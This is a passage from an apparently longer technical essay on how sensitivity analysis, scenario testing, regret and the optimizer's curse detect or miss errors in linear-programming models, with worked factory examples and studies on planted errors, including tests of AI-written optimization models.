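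In Ben-Tal and colleagues' account, sensitivity analysis studies how the optimal solution varies as the recorded data vary, and in particular whether it varies continuously. They say it is "aimed at a completely different question" from that of finding a plan that can withstand errors. On this view, a range is not at fault for missing PILOT4's violations, because it was not meant to detect them. This answers any complaint about the mathematics, but Higle and Wallace were objecting to how people use sensitivity analysis. They write that people have looked to it for years to assure them of the quality of solutions based on uncertain data, and an analyst who goes ahead with a plan because a range is wide is still misusing it in this way.

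A defender could also say that the NETLIB study is too strict because it allows no adjustment. Nemirovski describes the usual hope that small errors will do little harm or that small changes to the plan will repair the damage. The study disproves the first part of that hope for 13 problems, but robust plans give up little of the optimal value, so the second part remains open. Ben-Tal and colleagues themselves note that some variables in a linear program are not decisions but may be slacks or running totals, whose values follow from the real quantities. If x₈₈₀ is such a total, it will absorb the error in constraint 372 and pass it on to the other constraints in which it appears. Roos and den Hertog add that many constraints in practice need not hold for every conceivable error.

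How much protection a plan needs therefore depends on which decisions are final when the true figures arrive, and an ordinary linear program has no way to represent this. Higle and Wallace observe that its time periods usually show when decisions take effect, but not when someone makes them or what that person knows at the time. A company that makes furniture to order and one that makes it for stock can use the same linear program with the same data, and they will receive identical sensitivity reports. If both follow the solution for average demand, the first adapts its quantities to the orders and averages $4,165, while the second produces 150 desks and 125 tables and averages $865.

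## What does testing a plan against scenarios add?

Scenario testing computes what a fixed plan would earn in each of several scenarios. A scenario is a complete set of data, for example a profit figure for every product.

"Scenario analysis" can also mean solving the model again for each scenario and comparing the optimal plans. That is not enough for a manager who must commit to a plan in advance. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Normative Economic Models*, a guide for applied economists, Pannell (1996) suggests handling this case by constraining the model to one strategy, solving it for every combination of data, and repeating this for the other strategies of interest. The model then serves mainly as a simulator, although its optimal solutions still help the analyst choose which strategies to test.

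### Regret in the factory

Suppose a unit of x might earn $1.50, $3 or $4.50, while a unit of y still earns $2. Each scenario has a different optimal plan. The table shows each plan's profit in each scenario, with the regret in brackets. Regret is the gap between that profit and the best profit possible in that scenario.

| Plan (x, y) | x earns $1.50 | x earns $3 | x earns $4.50 | Largest regret |
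| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 80) | $160 (0) | $160 (20) | $160 (60) | $60 |
| (20, 60) | $150 (10) | $180 (0) | $210 (10) | $10 |
| (40, 20) | $100 (60) | $160 (20) | $220 (0) | $60 |

The range for x's profit is $2 to $4, so (20, 60) stops being optimal in two of the three scenarios, but it earns at most $10 less than the best plan in any scenario. Another plan becomes better past the end of a range, but its advantage starts at zero and may grow slowly.

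The minimax-regret rule, which Savage proposed in 1951, selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Here that plan is (20, 60), and no other feasible plan does as well. Making fewer than 20 units of x raises the regret above $10 if x earns $4.50, and making more than 20 raises it above $10 if x earns $1.50.

A different rule can lead to a different plan. A manager who wants the highest guaranteed profit would choose (0, 80), which earns $160 in every scenario, while (20, 60) can earn as little as $150. Regret measures only how far a plan's profit falls below the best plan's, so it gives no extra weight to a bad year.

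When a scenario changes the hours, the plan may become impossible, as it does with 95 machine hours. The analyst must then specify what the manager could still change, and at what cost, before scoring the plan.

### Seven energy futures

In *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) planned the energy supply of an industrial site in Germany from 2025 to 2045 under seven scenarios for the prices of electricity, natural gas, hydrogen and carbon certificates. They found the cheapest plan for each scenario, then calculated what each plan would cost in all seven, keeping its investments fixed but letting the site run its equipment as cheaply as possible. The plans' worst regret, meaning the largest extra cost compared with the cheapest plan for the same scenario, ranged from 6.1 to 30.9 percent of the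 cheapest plan's cost.

They then looked for the plan with the smallest worst regret by solving one larger linear program:

- minimize R
- subject to cost of the plan in scenario s ≤ (1 + R) × lowest possible cost in scenario s, for every s

The minimax-regret plan had a worst regret of 2.2 percent. The seven original plans did worse because each had committed the site to one fuel. Five relied on gas and had no hydrogen connection, and two switched to hydrogen and phased out the gas connection. Their regret averaged 3.2 percent in scenarios that favoured their own fuel and 10.4 percent in the others. Only the minimax-regret plan had both connections. Its boilers, installed in 2030, burn gas at first and can later burn hydrogen. As in Wallace's capacity example, the best plan was not optimal for any single scenario.

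### Changing one number at a time

An analyst can write seven scenarios by hand, but when many numbers are uncertain, the common practice is to change one number, record the result, and restore the original value before changing the next. This makes the test easy to interpret, because any change in the result must come from the number that was changed.

One-at-a-time testing cannot detect an interaction, meaning a joint effect that differs from the sum of the separate effects. In the earlier case of profits of $3.90 on x and $1.60 on y, neither change causes regret on its own, so the test misses the $14 of regret that the two cause together.

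These tests also stay close to the recorded data. Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, made the point with geometry. Rescale each uncertain number so that it runs from 0 to 1, with the recorded value in the middle. All the possible combinations then fill a cube with sides of length 1. A test that changes one number can move at most half a unit from the centre, so every test point lies inside the ball that just touches the cube's faces. With d uncertain numbers, the ball fills this share of the cube:

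π^(d/2) / (2^d × Γ(d/2 + 1))

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share is 79 percent for two numbers, 52 percent for three and 0.25 percent for ten. With ten numbers, the corners of the cube, where every number is at an extreme, are more than three times as far from the centre as any test point.

Saltelli overstates what the tests miss when he likens the ten-number case to "a state of total blindness" about what the model does. Any finite set of points fills none of the cube's volume, and if the effects of the numbers simply add up, testing them separately reveals everything. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) accept that one-at-a-time testing is adequate for a linear model. But a linear program is not a linear model in this sense. The profit of the fixed plan (20, 60) is 20p + 60q, where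 p and q are the profits on x and y, so the two effects add up. They can interact in the best achievable profit and the regret, because both depend on which plan is optimal.

Testing every combination is rarely practical. Pannell calculates that testing five values for each of eight numbers would require 390,625 solutions, or about nine months of computing at one minute per solution. Analysts can instead sample from the full range of combinations, either at random or using a design that spreads the points out. Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge that changing many inputs at once makes a model more likely to crash or malfunction, which discourages modellers from trying it. They see this greater chance of failure as an advantage because, in their experience, such an analysis nearly always uncovers errors in the model.

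### Dividing up the variance

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the uncertain numbers together and then works out how much each contributes. The variance-based version uses two indices. Let Y be the result of interest and Xᵢ one of the uncertain numbers, and assume that the numbers vary independently. The first-order index is:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

To compute it, the analyst fixes Xᵢ at one value, averages Y over all the other numbers, and measures how much this average varies as Xᵢ changes. The index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone found out the true value of Xᵢ. The total index also counts every interaction that involves Xᵢ:

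Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all the numbers except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

This is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone found out everything except Xᵢ.

For the factory, suppose x is equally likely to earn $3 or $3.90 and y is equally likely to earn $2 or $1.60. Let Y be the regret of (20, 60), which is $14 in one of the four combinations and zero in the other three. Its variance is 36.75. The average regret is zero when x earns $3 and $7 when x earns $3.90. The variance of these two averages is 12.25, so the first-order index for x is 12.25/36.75, or 1/3. The total index for x uses the variance that remains when the profit on y is fixed. When y earns $2, the regret is always zero, so its variance is zero. When y earns $1.60, the regret is either zero or $14, with a variance of 49. These two variances average 24.5, so the total index is 24.5/36.75, or 2/3. The indices for y are the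 same. The two first-order indices add up to 2/3, and the remaining 1/3 is the interaction between x and y, which both total indices include.

The answer depends heavily on which result the analyst studies. If Y is the best achievable profit instead of the regret, x's profit alone accounts for 65 percent of the variance, y's for 30 percent and the interaction for 5 percent. Someone who saw only those figures would conclude that the two profits act almost independently, although the plan earns less than the best plan only when they change together.

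A high first-order index means that a number is worth measuring more accurately, while a total index near zero means that the analyst can safely leave the number at its recorded value. Both conclusions depend on the assumed distributions.

Pannell doubts that elaborate indices are worth the trouble, and cites a comparison by Hamby in which a very simple index did better than all the complex ones. The simple index takes the difference between the results at a number's highest and lowest values and divides it by the result at the highest value. However, Hamby judged each index by how well it agreed with a composite of ten of them, so the comparison does not show that the simple index can detect an interaction. It would miss the one in the factory, where the regret is zero at both ends of each profit's range when the other profit stays at its recorded value.

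### Different plans with almost the same value

A scenario test checks one plan against different data, while modelling to generate alternatives, a method from around 1979, keeps the data fixed and looks for very different plans that are almost as good as the best one. The analyst first finds the optimal value, then adds a constraint that any plan's value must be within a chosen tolerance of it. The analyst then replaces the original objective with a quantity of interest and solves for its smallest and largest values.

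Suppose the factory accepts any plan that earns at least $165, which is $15 below the best. It can then make anywhere from 5 to 35 units of x and from 30 to 75 units of y. The two choices constrain each other, since a factory that makes 35 units of x can make only 30 of y.

In *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, Neumann and Brown (2019) applied the method to a fully renewable European power system with 100 regions. The cheapest design cost €246 billion a year and generated more than three quarters of its electricity from wind. Spending 0.5 percent more allowed onshore wind capacity to vary by about 200 gigawatts in either direction and offshore capacity by about 150.

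| Change from the cheapest design | Extra cost needed |
| --- | --- |
| Cut solar capacity by a third | 1 percent |
| Build no onshore wind | 4 percent |
| Build no offshore wind | 7.5 percent |
| Build no solar | 10 percent |

Every design within 10 percent of the lowest cost had more than 500 gigawatts of wind capacity, some hydrogen storage and some grid reinforcement. None of them needed batteries. A government facing local opposition to wind turbines could learn much more from these results than from the single cheapest design, which does not show how much a concession would cost.

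A search can miss alternatives, however. *ORACLE* (Turan, Moret and Bardow, 2025) compared search methods on a model of the Swiss energy system and found that the usual ones overlooked large parts of the near-optimal space. Its method bounds that space with an inner shape and an outer one. The inner shape contains all mixtures of the plans found so far, which must also be near-optimal because the model is convex. The outer shape contains everything the search has not yet ruled out. The search continues until the largest gap between the two shapes is acceptably small.

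Near-optimal plans computed from one set of data are alternatives only if those data are right. *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility* (2023) contrasts them with the output of global sensitivity analysis, in which each sampled set of data has its own optimal plan. Several studies now combine the two methods. In *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems*, Neumann and Brown (2021) repeated their search for near-optimal plans under different costs for wind, solar, batteries and hydrogen storage, solving more than 50,000 problems. They found a wide choice of designs throughout the range of costs they considered.

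Schricker and colleagues go further by requiring a single plan to be near-optimal in every scenario. With the recorded profits, a tolerance of $15 allows the factory to make between 5 and 35 units of x. If the regret must stay within $15 whether x earns $1.50, $3 or $4.50, the range narrows to between 18 and 22 units. For the German site, a regret tolerance of 2.5 percent left capacity ranges that were on average about 30 percent as wide as those at 10 percent, and raising the tolerance to 3.5 percent doubled their width. Much of this freedom consisted of equipment that the site could afford to install but would hardly use.

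The choice of tolerance has no firm basis. Schricker and colleagues cite evidence that real European electricity systems departed from the cost-optimal solution by more than 40 percent over 30 years, far beyond the tolerances these studies normally allow.

### What published studies do

The most recent survey, published in 2019, covers modelling in general, not only optimization. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 in 19 fields. Of the 280 papers they kept, 41 percent used a global method, 34 percent changed one number at a time, and the other 25 percent used an unclear method or contained no sensitivity analysis. Fewer than a tenth of the models were definitely linear, so one-at-a-time testing was hard to justify in most cases.

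Practice varied widely between fields. More than 70 percent of the papers in immunology and microbiology used global methods, compared with about 20 percent in business, management and accounting. In decision science, the field closest to planning, 9 of the 22 papers used global methods and 7 used one-at-a-time tests. Because the sample consisted of highly cited papers, Saltelli and colleagues expect ordinary practice to be no better. They acknowledge that they advocate global methods and cannot speak for everyone who does sensitivity analysis.

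In an earlier survey, Ferretti, Saltelli and Tarantola (2016) counted keywords instead of reading papers, and found that only a modest fraction of sensitivity analyses were global. Part of the difference in results comes from the method, since a keyword search misses papers that use a simple global technique without naming it.

Pannell, writing in 1996, found that economists had published hardly any advice on how to do sensitivity analysis, although they used it constantly. The full procedure Pannell recommends has nine steps:

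1. Choose a realistic range for each uncertain number, not a uniform 10 or 20 percent.
2. Vary the numbers one at a time.
3. Identify those that barely affect the main decisions.
4. Drop them, and consider which of the others tend to move together.
5. Test combinations of the remaining numbers.
6. Summarize how the best strategy changes, including any break-even values.
7. Pick a provisional best strategy and some rivals.
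8. Constrain the model to each of these strategies and repeat the tests.
9. Draw a conclusion.

Pannell also offers two shorter versions. One omits steps 7 and 8, and the other also omits steps 4 and 5. Both save time by leaving out the step that scores fixed plans, so an analyst who uses either one learns when the best strategy changes but may not learn how much worse the old one would then perform.

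The conclusion should take one of four forms: do X; do X or Y depending on the circumstances; do either, whichever you like; or, if in doubt, do X. The range over which a plan stays optimal isn't enough to tell the second form from the third, because the difference depends on how much a wrong choice would lose. In Pannell's model of a farm in Western Australia, the best plan puts 60 percent of the land under crops, but anything from 40 to 70 percent comes within $5,000 of the maximum profit. This fits the third form, since a farmer who prefers less cropping for other reasons can choose a lower share within that range. The factory's regret table supports the fourth form, with 20 units of x and 60 of y as the plan to use when the profit on x is in doubt.

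### Who chooses the scenarios?

That advice depends on the three scenarios in the table. If x might also earn $6, the largest regret of (20, 60) rises to $40. The minimax-regret plan becomes about 27 units of x and 47 of y, with a largest regret of about $27. This plan is not at a corner of the feasible region, so no single profit figure would make it the only optimum. The largest regret usually comes from an extreme scenario, so whoever sets the extremes strongly influences the plan.

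Sources differ on how wide a range of values to test. Pannell suggests a range that the true value has only a 10 percent chance of falling outside, while Neumann and Brown recommend making cost ranges as wide as possible so that they exclude nothing plausible. Saltelli and colleagues, drawing on the economist Edward Leamer, point out that an honest analysis can produce a spread of results too wide to please the client, which can tempt modellers to narrow the input ranges until the output looks better.

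Organizations sometimes plan for a single official scenario. *Onward Through the Fog*, a RAND report by Hodges and Pyles (1990), describes how the US Air Force calculated its need for spare parts from one approved war scenario, which left out damage to air bases. When analysts simulated a typical enemy attack on three bases on the first day, the number of aircraft not fully fit for their missions a month later was about double the original projection. Defenders of the single scenario argued that it put everyone competing for the budget on equal terms and produced one number instead of a range. Hodges and Pyles reply that planners could keep the single number and test it against several scenarios.

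Testing a plan against more scenarios does not help if nobody knows how far off the data might be. Hodges and Pyles argue that a sensitivity analysis supports a conclusion only when the ranges it tests are certain to contain the true values, and that estimates of how often parts would fail in wartime could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Planners also cannot write a scenario for an error that nobody suspects.

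One alternative they propose is an a fortiori argument, which needs a limit in only one direction. The analyst finds conditions under which a plan wins, then shows that reality can differ from them only in ways that favour the plan. In the factory, (20, 60) and (0, 80) earn the same when x earns $2, and any higher profit on x favours (20, 60). A manager who is certain that x earns more than $2 can therefore rule out (0, 80) without knowing how much more it might earn.

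Hodges and Pyles made this argument for a scheme in which air bases would share spare parts and repair the most urgently needed ones first. The scheme performed well in a model where failures were more predictable than in reality and managers had less room to improvise, so Hodges and Pyles expected it to do even better in a real war. Critics replied that it could do worse, because a war could also disrupt the command and information systems it relied on.

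## Which exploited errors do these checks catch, and which do they miss?

Planners can't write a scenario for an error that nobody suspects, but they may still detect it from the solver's ordinary report. We can test this on the factory because we know its true data and its best plan, 20 units of x and 60 of y.

Suppose a clerk records the profit on x as $4.20 instead of $3. The solver picks (40, 20), the same plan as when the clerk recorded $5, and predicts $208 for a plan that really earns $160. Ranging gives a useful warning, since a fall of only 20 cents in the profit on x would change the plan. If the clerk records $6 instead, the solver picks the same bad plan and predicts $280, but the allowable fall is $2, or 33 percent. The larger error looks safer because ranging measures the distance from the recorded number to the point where the plan changes, without using the true number. Wendell's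 tolerance has the same weakness. With x recorded at $6, the wrong plan has a tolerance of 20 percent, compared with 14 percent for the right plan under the true data.

If an error in one number has changed the plan, the true number must lie outside the reported range. In this example, the error is always $1 larger than the allowable fall. A wide range is therefore reassuring only if there is already good reason to think the error is small. The lower end of the range is more informative than its width, because it stays at $4 whatever the clerk writes down. A manager who learns that the plan is right only if x earns more than $4 can compare that figure with what the product usually earns.

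The table adds five other errors, each planted separately in the correct model.

| Planted error | Solver's plan | Predicted profit | Actual result | Clue in the solver's report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit on x of $4.20 instead of $3 | (40, 20) | $208 | Earns $160 | Plan changes if the profit on x falls by $0.20 |
| Profit on x of $6 instead of $3 | (40, 20) | $280 | Earns $160 | Plan changes if the profit on x falls by $2 |
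| Machine time for x of 1.8 hours instead of 2 | (25, 55) | $185 | Needs 105 machine hours | Machine-hour price of $1.25 |
| Machine time for x of 1 hour instead of 2 | (40, 40) | $200 | Needs 120 machine hours | Machine-hour price of $0 |
| Hourly wage $1.20 too high | (40, 20) | $88 | Earns $160 | Plan changes if the profit on x falls by $0.20 or on y rises by $0.10 |
| No limit on machine hours | (40, 40) | $200 | Needs 120 machine hours | None |
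| Constant profit on x of $4.50, when it really falls with volume | (40, 20) | $220 | Earns $80 | Plan changes if the profit on x falls by $0.50 |

### Small slips and gross mistakes

A small error in a profit figure can do only limited harm. On the recorded data, the solver's plan looks at least as good as the right plan, so its true shortfall is at most the error times the difference in quantity. When the clerk overstates the profit on x by $1.20 a unit, the plan makes 20 units too many, so the loss is at most $24. With the same difference in quantity, a 10-cent error could cost at most $2. Ranging is therefore most dependable for small profit errors, which do the least harm. Small errors in the constraints can do far more damage, as in PILOT4.

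Catching gross mistakes requires comparing the model with something outside it. Brown and Rosenthal advise using simple arithmetic to set a limit on every decision before solving. For example, they ask how many cars a manufacturer could build with all the steel the world produces in a year. If the model's figures give 2.1 cars, or 10 trillion, either the steel needed per car is wrong or the model misdescribes how cars use steel. The same kind of test would catch the $6 if x sells for $5, but not $4.20, so here the two checks complement each other.

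### Errors in the matrix

Errors in the machine time for x follow the same pattern as errors in its profit. If the clerk enters 1.8 hours instead of 2, the report shows a price of $1.25 per machine hour and the plan makes 25 units of x. Their product is a loss of about $31 for each extra hour that a unit of x needs, so the analyst has good reason to time the job again. If the clerk enters 1 hour, the machines appear to have spare time, as they did when the clerk entered 1,000 machine hours. The price of a machine hour is again zero, so the same formula gives a loss of zero for errors in machine time.

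Scenario testing doesn't help much with the larger error. If the analyst holds the plan at (40, 40) and raises both recorded machine times by 10 percent, the plan seems to need 88 of the 100 available hours. The factory will discover the mistake in the first week, when the plan turns out to need 120 hours. An overstated profit can go unnoticed much longer, because the plan is feasible and only the accounts will show that it earns too little.

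### One cause behind several errors

Both products need one labour hour, so if the clerk enters an hourly wage that is $1.20 too high, both profits are $1.20 too low. The model then shows x earning $1.80 and y earning $0.80. Making 60 units of y is no longer optimal, so the solver switches to (40, 20).

The separate ranges describe this badly. They show that the plan stays optimal if the profit on x alone rises by any amount, or if the profit on y alone rises by up to 10 cents. But a lower wage would raise both profits together, and the plan changes when the wage is 20 cents lower. Parametric analysis finds that figure if the analyst varies the wage itself, but the analyst must know that both profits depend on the wage, which a solver's list of coefficients doesn't show. Comparing the forecast with the result may not expose the error either, because the factory expects $88 and earns $160,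 and few managers investigate a profit that is higher than expected.

An error that scales both profits equally does not change the plan, but it does distort the forecast. If an exchange rate makes both profits 10 percent too high, the forecast is $198 a week instead of $180. If keeping the factory open costs $190 a week, it would wrongly appear to cover that cost.

### A missing constraint

A missing constraint has no shadow price, because the solver computes prices only for the constraints it receives. Without the limit on machine hours, the plan is (40, 40). Its sensitivity report has no entry for machine hours and makes the plan look stable. The plan stays optimal if the profit on x falls by up to a third or rises by any amount, or if the profit on y rises by up to half.

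A missing limit may show up indirectly, because it can make the remaining limits seem more valuable than they are. Here a labour hour is priced at $2 instead of its true $1, and a manager who knows that extra workers would have to wait for a machine might question that figure. Brown and Rosenthal recommend explaining the whole dual problem in words, and they regard a dual that makes no sense as evidence that the model needs more work. The solver flags a problem only if the labour limit is missing too, since nothing then restricts the output of y and the solver reports unlimited profit.

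### A wrong functional form

A linear program assumes that each unit of x earns the same amount. Suppose that customers pay less as the factory sells more, so that the average profit on x is 5 − 0.1x dollars per unit. The clerk accurately records $4.50 per unit in a week when the factory made five units. The solver's plan then calls for 40 units, at which the average is only $1, so total profit is $80 instead of the forecast $220. Ranging tests other values for the profit per unit, but it still assumes that the value is the same at every volume.

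Brown and Rosenthal's limits on decisions also help with this, since a straight line is usually a fair approximation close to past experience. If the analyst allows at most 10 units of x, twice what the factory has tried, the solver picks (10, 70). The predicted earnings are $185, and the plan actually earns $180.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which the fitted model is accurate and perfectly stable. The outcome depends on a decision t between 0 and 1. It rises in a straight line until t is, say, 0.9, then drops steeply to zero at t = 1. An analyst with unlimited data, spread evenly over all values of t, fits a straight line through the origin. Its mean squared error is only about 3 percent of the square of the peak outcome. Because the fitted line keeps rising, the optimizer chooses t = 1, where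 the line predicts 95 percent of the peak but the actual outcome is zero. Refitting the line to new data gives the same line and therefore the same decision.

### The optimizer's curse

A forecast can be too high even if nobody has made a mistake. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's basic example, in which a decision-maker chooses among options that are all truly worth zero. The estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. But the decision-maker picks the highest estimate, and the highest of several is usually positive.

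| Number of options | Average overestimate of the winner |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

These figures are multiples of the standard deviation. If each estimate has a standard deviation of $10,000, the winner of ten equally good options will fall short of its estimate by $15,400 on average.

Ben-Haim gives a short proof that the average disappointment is never negative, whatever the true values are. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and the winner's true value is no higher than that option's. So the winner's overestimate is at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero because its estimate is unbiased.

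The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects figures affected by a simulation error. With three options whose true values are −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time. The curse also weakens when the options share errors, because choosing the highest estimate doesn't select for a favourable error if all the estimates are too high or too low together.

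A linear program has the same problem. Suppose the estimate of x's profit is equally likely to be $1.50 or $4.50 when the truth is $3, so it is right on average. At $1.50 the solver picks (0, 80) and predicts $160. At $4.50 it picks (40, 20) and predicts $220. Both plans actually earn $160, but the forecasts average $190 because the same estimate is used to choose the plan and to forecast its profit. If the factory made 20 units of x and 60 of y regardless of the estimate, the forecasts would be $150 and $210, which average the $180 that this plan earns.

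### Why varying the winner's inputs doesn't help

Varying an uncertain estimate up and down can miss the true value of a winning option, because the variations are centred on the recorded estimate, which is too high. Suppose ten options all have a true value of zero and the winner has an estimate of 1.5. Varying that estimate by one standard deviation each way gives a range of 0.5 to 2.5, which excludes the true value.

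For an option chosen beforehand, a range of one standard deviation either side of its estimate contains the true value 68 percent of the time. This falls to 59 percent for the winner of three equal options and 18 percent for the winner of ten, because the range isn't adjusted for the selection.

Solving the model again for each variation raises the forecast further. When the recorded profit on x is $4, the best profit is $200. If the analyst also tries $3 and $5, the best profits are $180 and $240, for an average of $210. The best profit is a convex function of the profit on x, so symmetric variation can raise its average but never lower it. Global sensitivity analysis that samples around the recorded values has the same problem, no matter how many combinations the analyst tries.

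### Smith and Winkler's correction

Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as noisy evidence and combining it with what the decision-maker believed beforehand:

1. State a prior distribution for the true values of the options.
2. State how the estimates vary around the true values.
3. Use Bayes' rule to find the average true value of each option, given all the estimates.
4. Choose the option with the highest such average.

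If the prior and the errors are both normal and independent across options, the corrected value is:

prior mean + [prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)] × (estimate − prior mean)

The less reliable the estimate, the closer the corrected value moves to the prior mean. The correction can change which option is chosen as well as the forecast. Suppose options of a certain kind are worth 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. One has an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 4, and another has an estimate of 8 with a standard error of 1. Their corrected values are 6 and 7.4, so the second is the better choice.

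The correction removes the curse because each corrected value is the expected true value given all the estimates. Choosing the highest uses no further information, so it adds no bias. The correction depends on the two distributions, though, and Ben-Haim asks where a decision-maker would get them. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction for experiments depends on the decision-maker's aim, such as valuing the chosen option accurately or minimizing regret.

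The correction can fail to fix gross mistakes. Suppose products like x have earned $3 on average, and the analyst considers this prior and the estimate equally reliable, so the correction averages them. A recorded $4.20 becomes $3.60, which restores the right plan, but a recorded $6 becomes $4.50, and the solver still picks the wrong plan, (40, 20). The correction fails in the second case because its formula assumes ordinary estimation errors, and the $6 came from a clerk who wrote down the wrong number.

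### Large gains where none are possible

Bastani and colleagues tested how badly a stable forecast can mislead by simulating a problem in which no plan could do better than another. They based it on programmes that assign refugees to cities to increase employment. A prediction model estimates each refugee's chance of finding work in each of 43 locations, and an optimizer then assigns the refugees within each location's capacity. In the simulation, a refugee's chances depended on personal characteristics and on the location, but no location suited some refugees better than others, so every assignment that filled all the locations had the same expected employment rate.

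Bastani and colleagues evaluated the optimized assignment with the prediction model and found gains of around 60 percent, within the 22 to 75 percent range of published estimates for real programmes. These gains were false, but they stayed large when the researchers refitted the model to resampled data, a common stability check.

Splitting the data removes the original form of the curse, because the random errors in one half are unrelated to those in the other, but it doesn't remove a bias that both halves share. Analysts usually regularize a prediction model to avoid fitting noise, and this can bias its estimates in the same direction every time. The optimizer then selects the cases where that bias makes an option look better than it is.

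Researchers nevertheless rely on such checks. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, optimized a decision and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 used a model to estimate the improvement, and 35 used the same model that had produced the decision. Nineteen cited stability as a justification.

Bastani and colleagues recommend using actual outcomes instead. If past assignments were random with known probabilities, the analyst can look only at refugees who went where the new plan would have sent them, and give more weight to those whose assignment was less likely. This estimate is unbiased as long as the plan came from separate data, but it can be very imprecise with 43 locations. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the teams behind the published estimates used this kind of method to establish that its programme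 does produce gains.

### Dantzig's diet

Sometimes an error is obvious from the plan itself. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes an account that Dantzig published in 1990. In the early 1950s, while Dantzig was at RAND, a doctor advised him to lose weight. He set up a linear program with more than 500 foods and a limit of 1,500 calories a day. To avoid feeling hungry, he maximized the total weight of the food minus its water content. He told his wife, Anne, that he would eat whatever the computer prescribed.

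The first diet was odd but conceivable, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. The data listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water, so all of its weight counted towards fullness. Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food and removed it. The next day's diet included 200 bouillon cubes. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. His doctor explained that the nutritional requirements had no limit on salt because most people have enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig set a limit of three cubes, which he describes as the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming.

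The third diet called for two pounds of bran a day. When he limited the bran, the computer replaced it with two pounds of molasses, which had similar nutrients. Anne then took over and put him on her own diet, which used some ideas from the computer's diets, and he lost 22 pounds.

After each repair, the optimizer exploited a different weakness in the model. The vinegar came from a gross mistake in the data, and the bouillon from a missing constraint. The bran and molasses suggest that the objective was also wrong, since a second pound of bran doesn't satisfy hunger as the first might.

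Changing one number at a time might not have been enough even for the vinegar, because two of its figures were wrong. A 1,500-calorie diet could include 500 gallons of it only if the data listed vinegar at 3 calories a gallon or less, which is far too low. If only the water content had been corrected, to about 95 percent for household vinegar, 500 gallons would still have counted as roughly 200 pounds of filling food, and the computer would probably have prescribed it again.

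Dantzig caught these errors because the diets were obviously absurd. A plan of 40 units of x and 20 of y doesn't look absurd, so a manager would have to know the business well to object to it.

### Experiments with planted errors

A few experiments have measured how many planted errors a check can find. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, tested ways to check models that AI systems write from plain-language descriptions. They took 326 correct models of short word problems, made 6,947 faulty versions with one planted error each, and ran tests based on sensitivity analysis and duality. One test increases a capacity and checks that the optimum gets no worse. Another makes an activity prohibitively expensive and checks that the result matches a model without that activity. A third swaps all the numbers of two products that play identical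 roles and checks that the optimal value stays the same.

The tests raised no false alarms on the correct models and caught 56.1 percent of the core formulation errors, which are the first five in the table. The middle column shows the results when the tests could also use a separate, correct statement of the problem's structure. In the last column, most of that structure came from the model under test.

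| Planted error | Caught with a separate statement | Caught without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximizing instead of minimizing, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
| Reversed inequality | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Missing term in the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Missing constraint | 42.9% | 0% |
| Two right-hand sides exchanged | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| One number multiplied by ten | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Whole objective doubled | 0% | 0% |

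The checks caught no missing constraints because a model without a constraint is still consistent with itself. The error of multiplying a number by ten resembles the factory's $6 profit. If the analyst varies that number alone, the faulty model responds in the same direction as a correct one. Almost all the detections came from swapping two products, which can't be done on the factory because only x has a demand limit. All these errors arose in turning the description into a model. If the description itself gave a profit of $6, a model that used $6 would pass every test.

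Comparing a model with its description caught more errors than the tests did. On a smaller set of 132 faulty and 60 correct models, the tests caught 47.7 percent of the faulty models and rejected none of the correct ones. A language model that compared each formulation with its description five times and took a majority vote caught 93.2 percent of the faulty models but rejected 11.7 percent of the correct ones.

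Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi (2025), in *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models*, had AI systems write tests from the descriptions of about 100 problems. The tests caught 69 to 76 percent of errors planted one at a time in the constraints. Zadorojniy and colleagues explain that a test comparing the plan with a known optimum can detect a mistake in a binding constraint but may miss one in a constraint with room to spare, because that mistake may leave the optimum unchanged.

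The closest evidence on how well people catch such errors comes from spreadsheets. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reports that inspectors found 60 percent of errors on average in nine experiments with over 1,000 participants. In one study of experienced developers, half of the 14 errors had detection rates below 40 percent. Omissions, such as the missing salt limit, are especially hard to notice. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) cautions that realistic errors are extremely difficult to plant and that earlier experiments had not selected errors by frequency or visibility. Detection rates therefore depend heavily on which errors the experimenter picks.

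These experiments show what automated tests and careful readers can do, but none measured what share of errors people find using an ordinary sensitivity report of shadow prices and ranges.

### Using the report to direct checking

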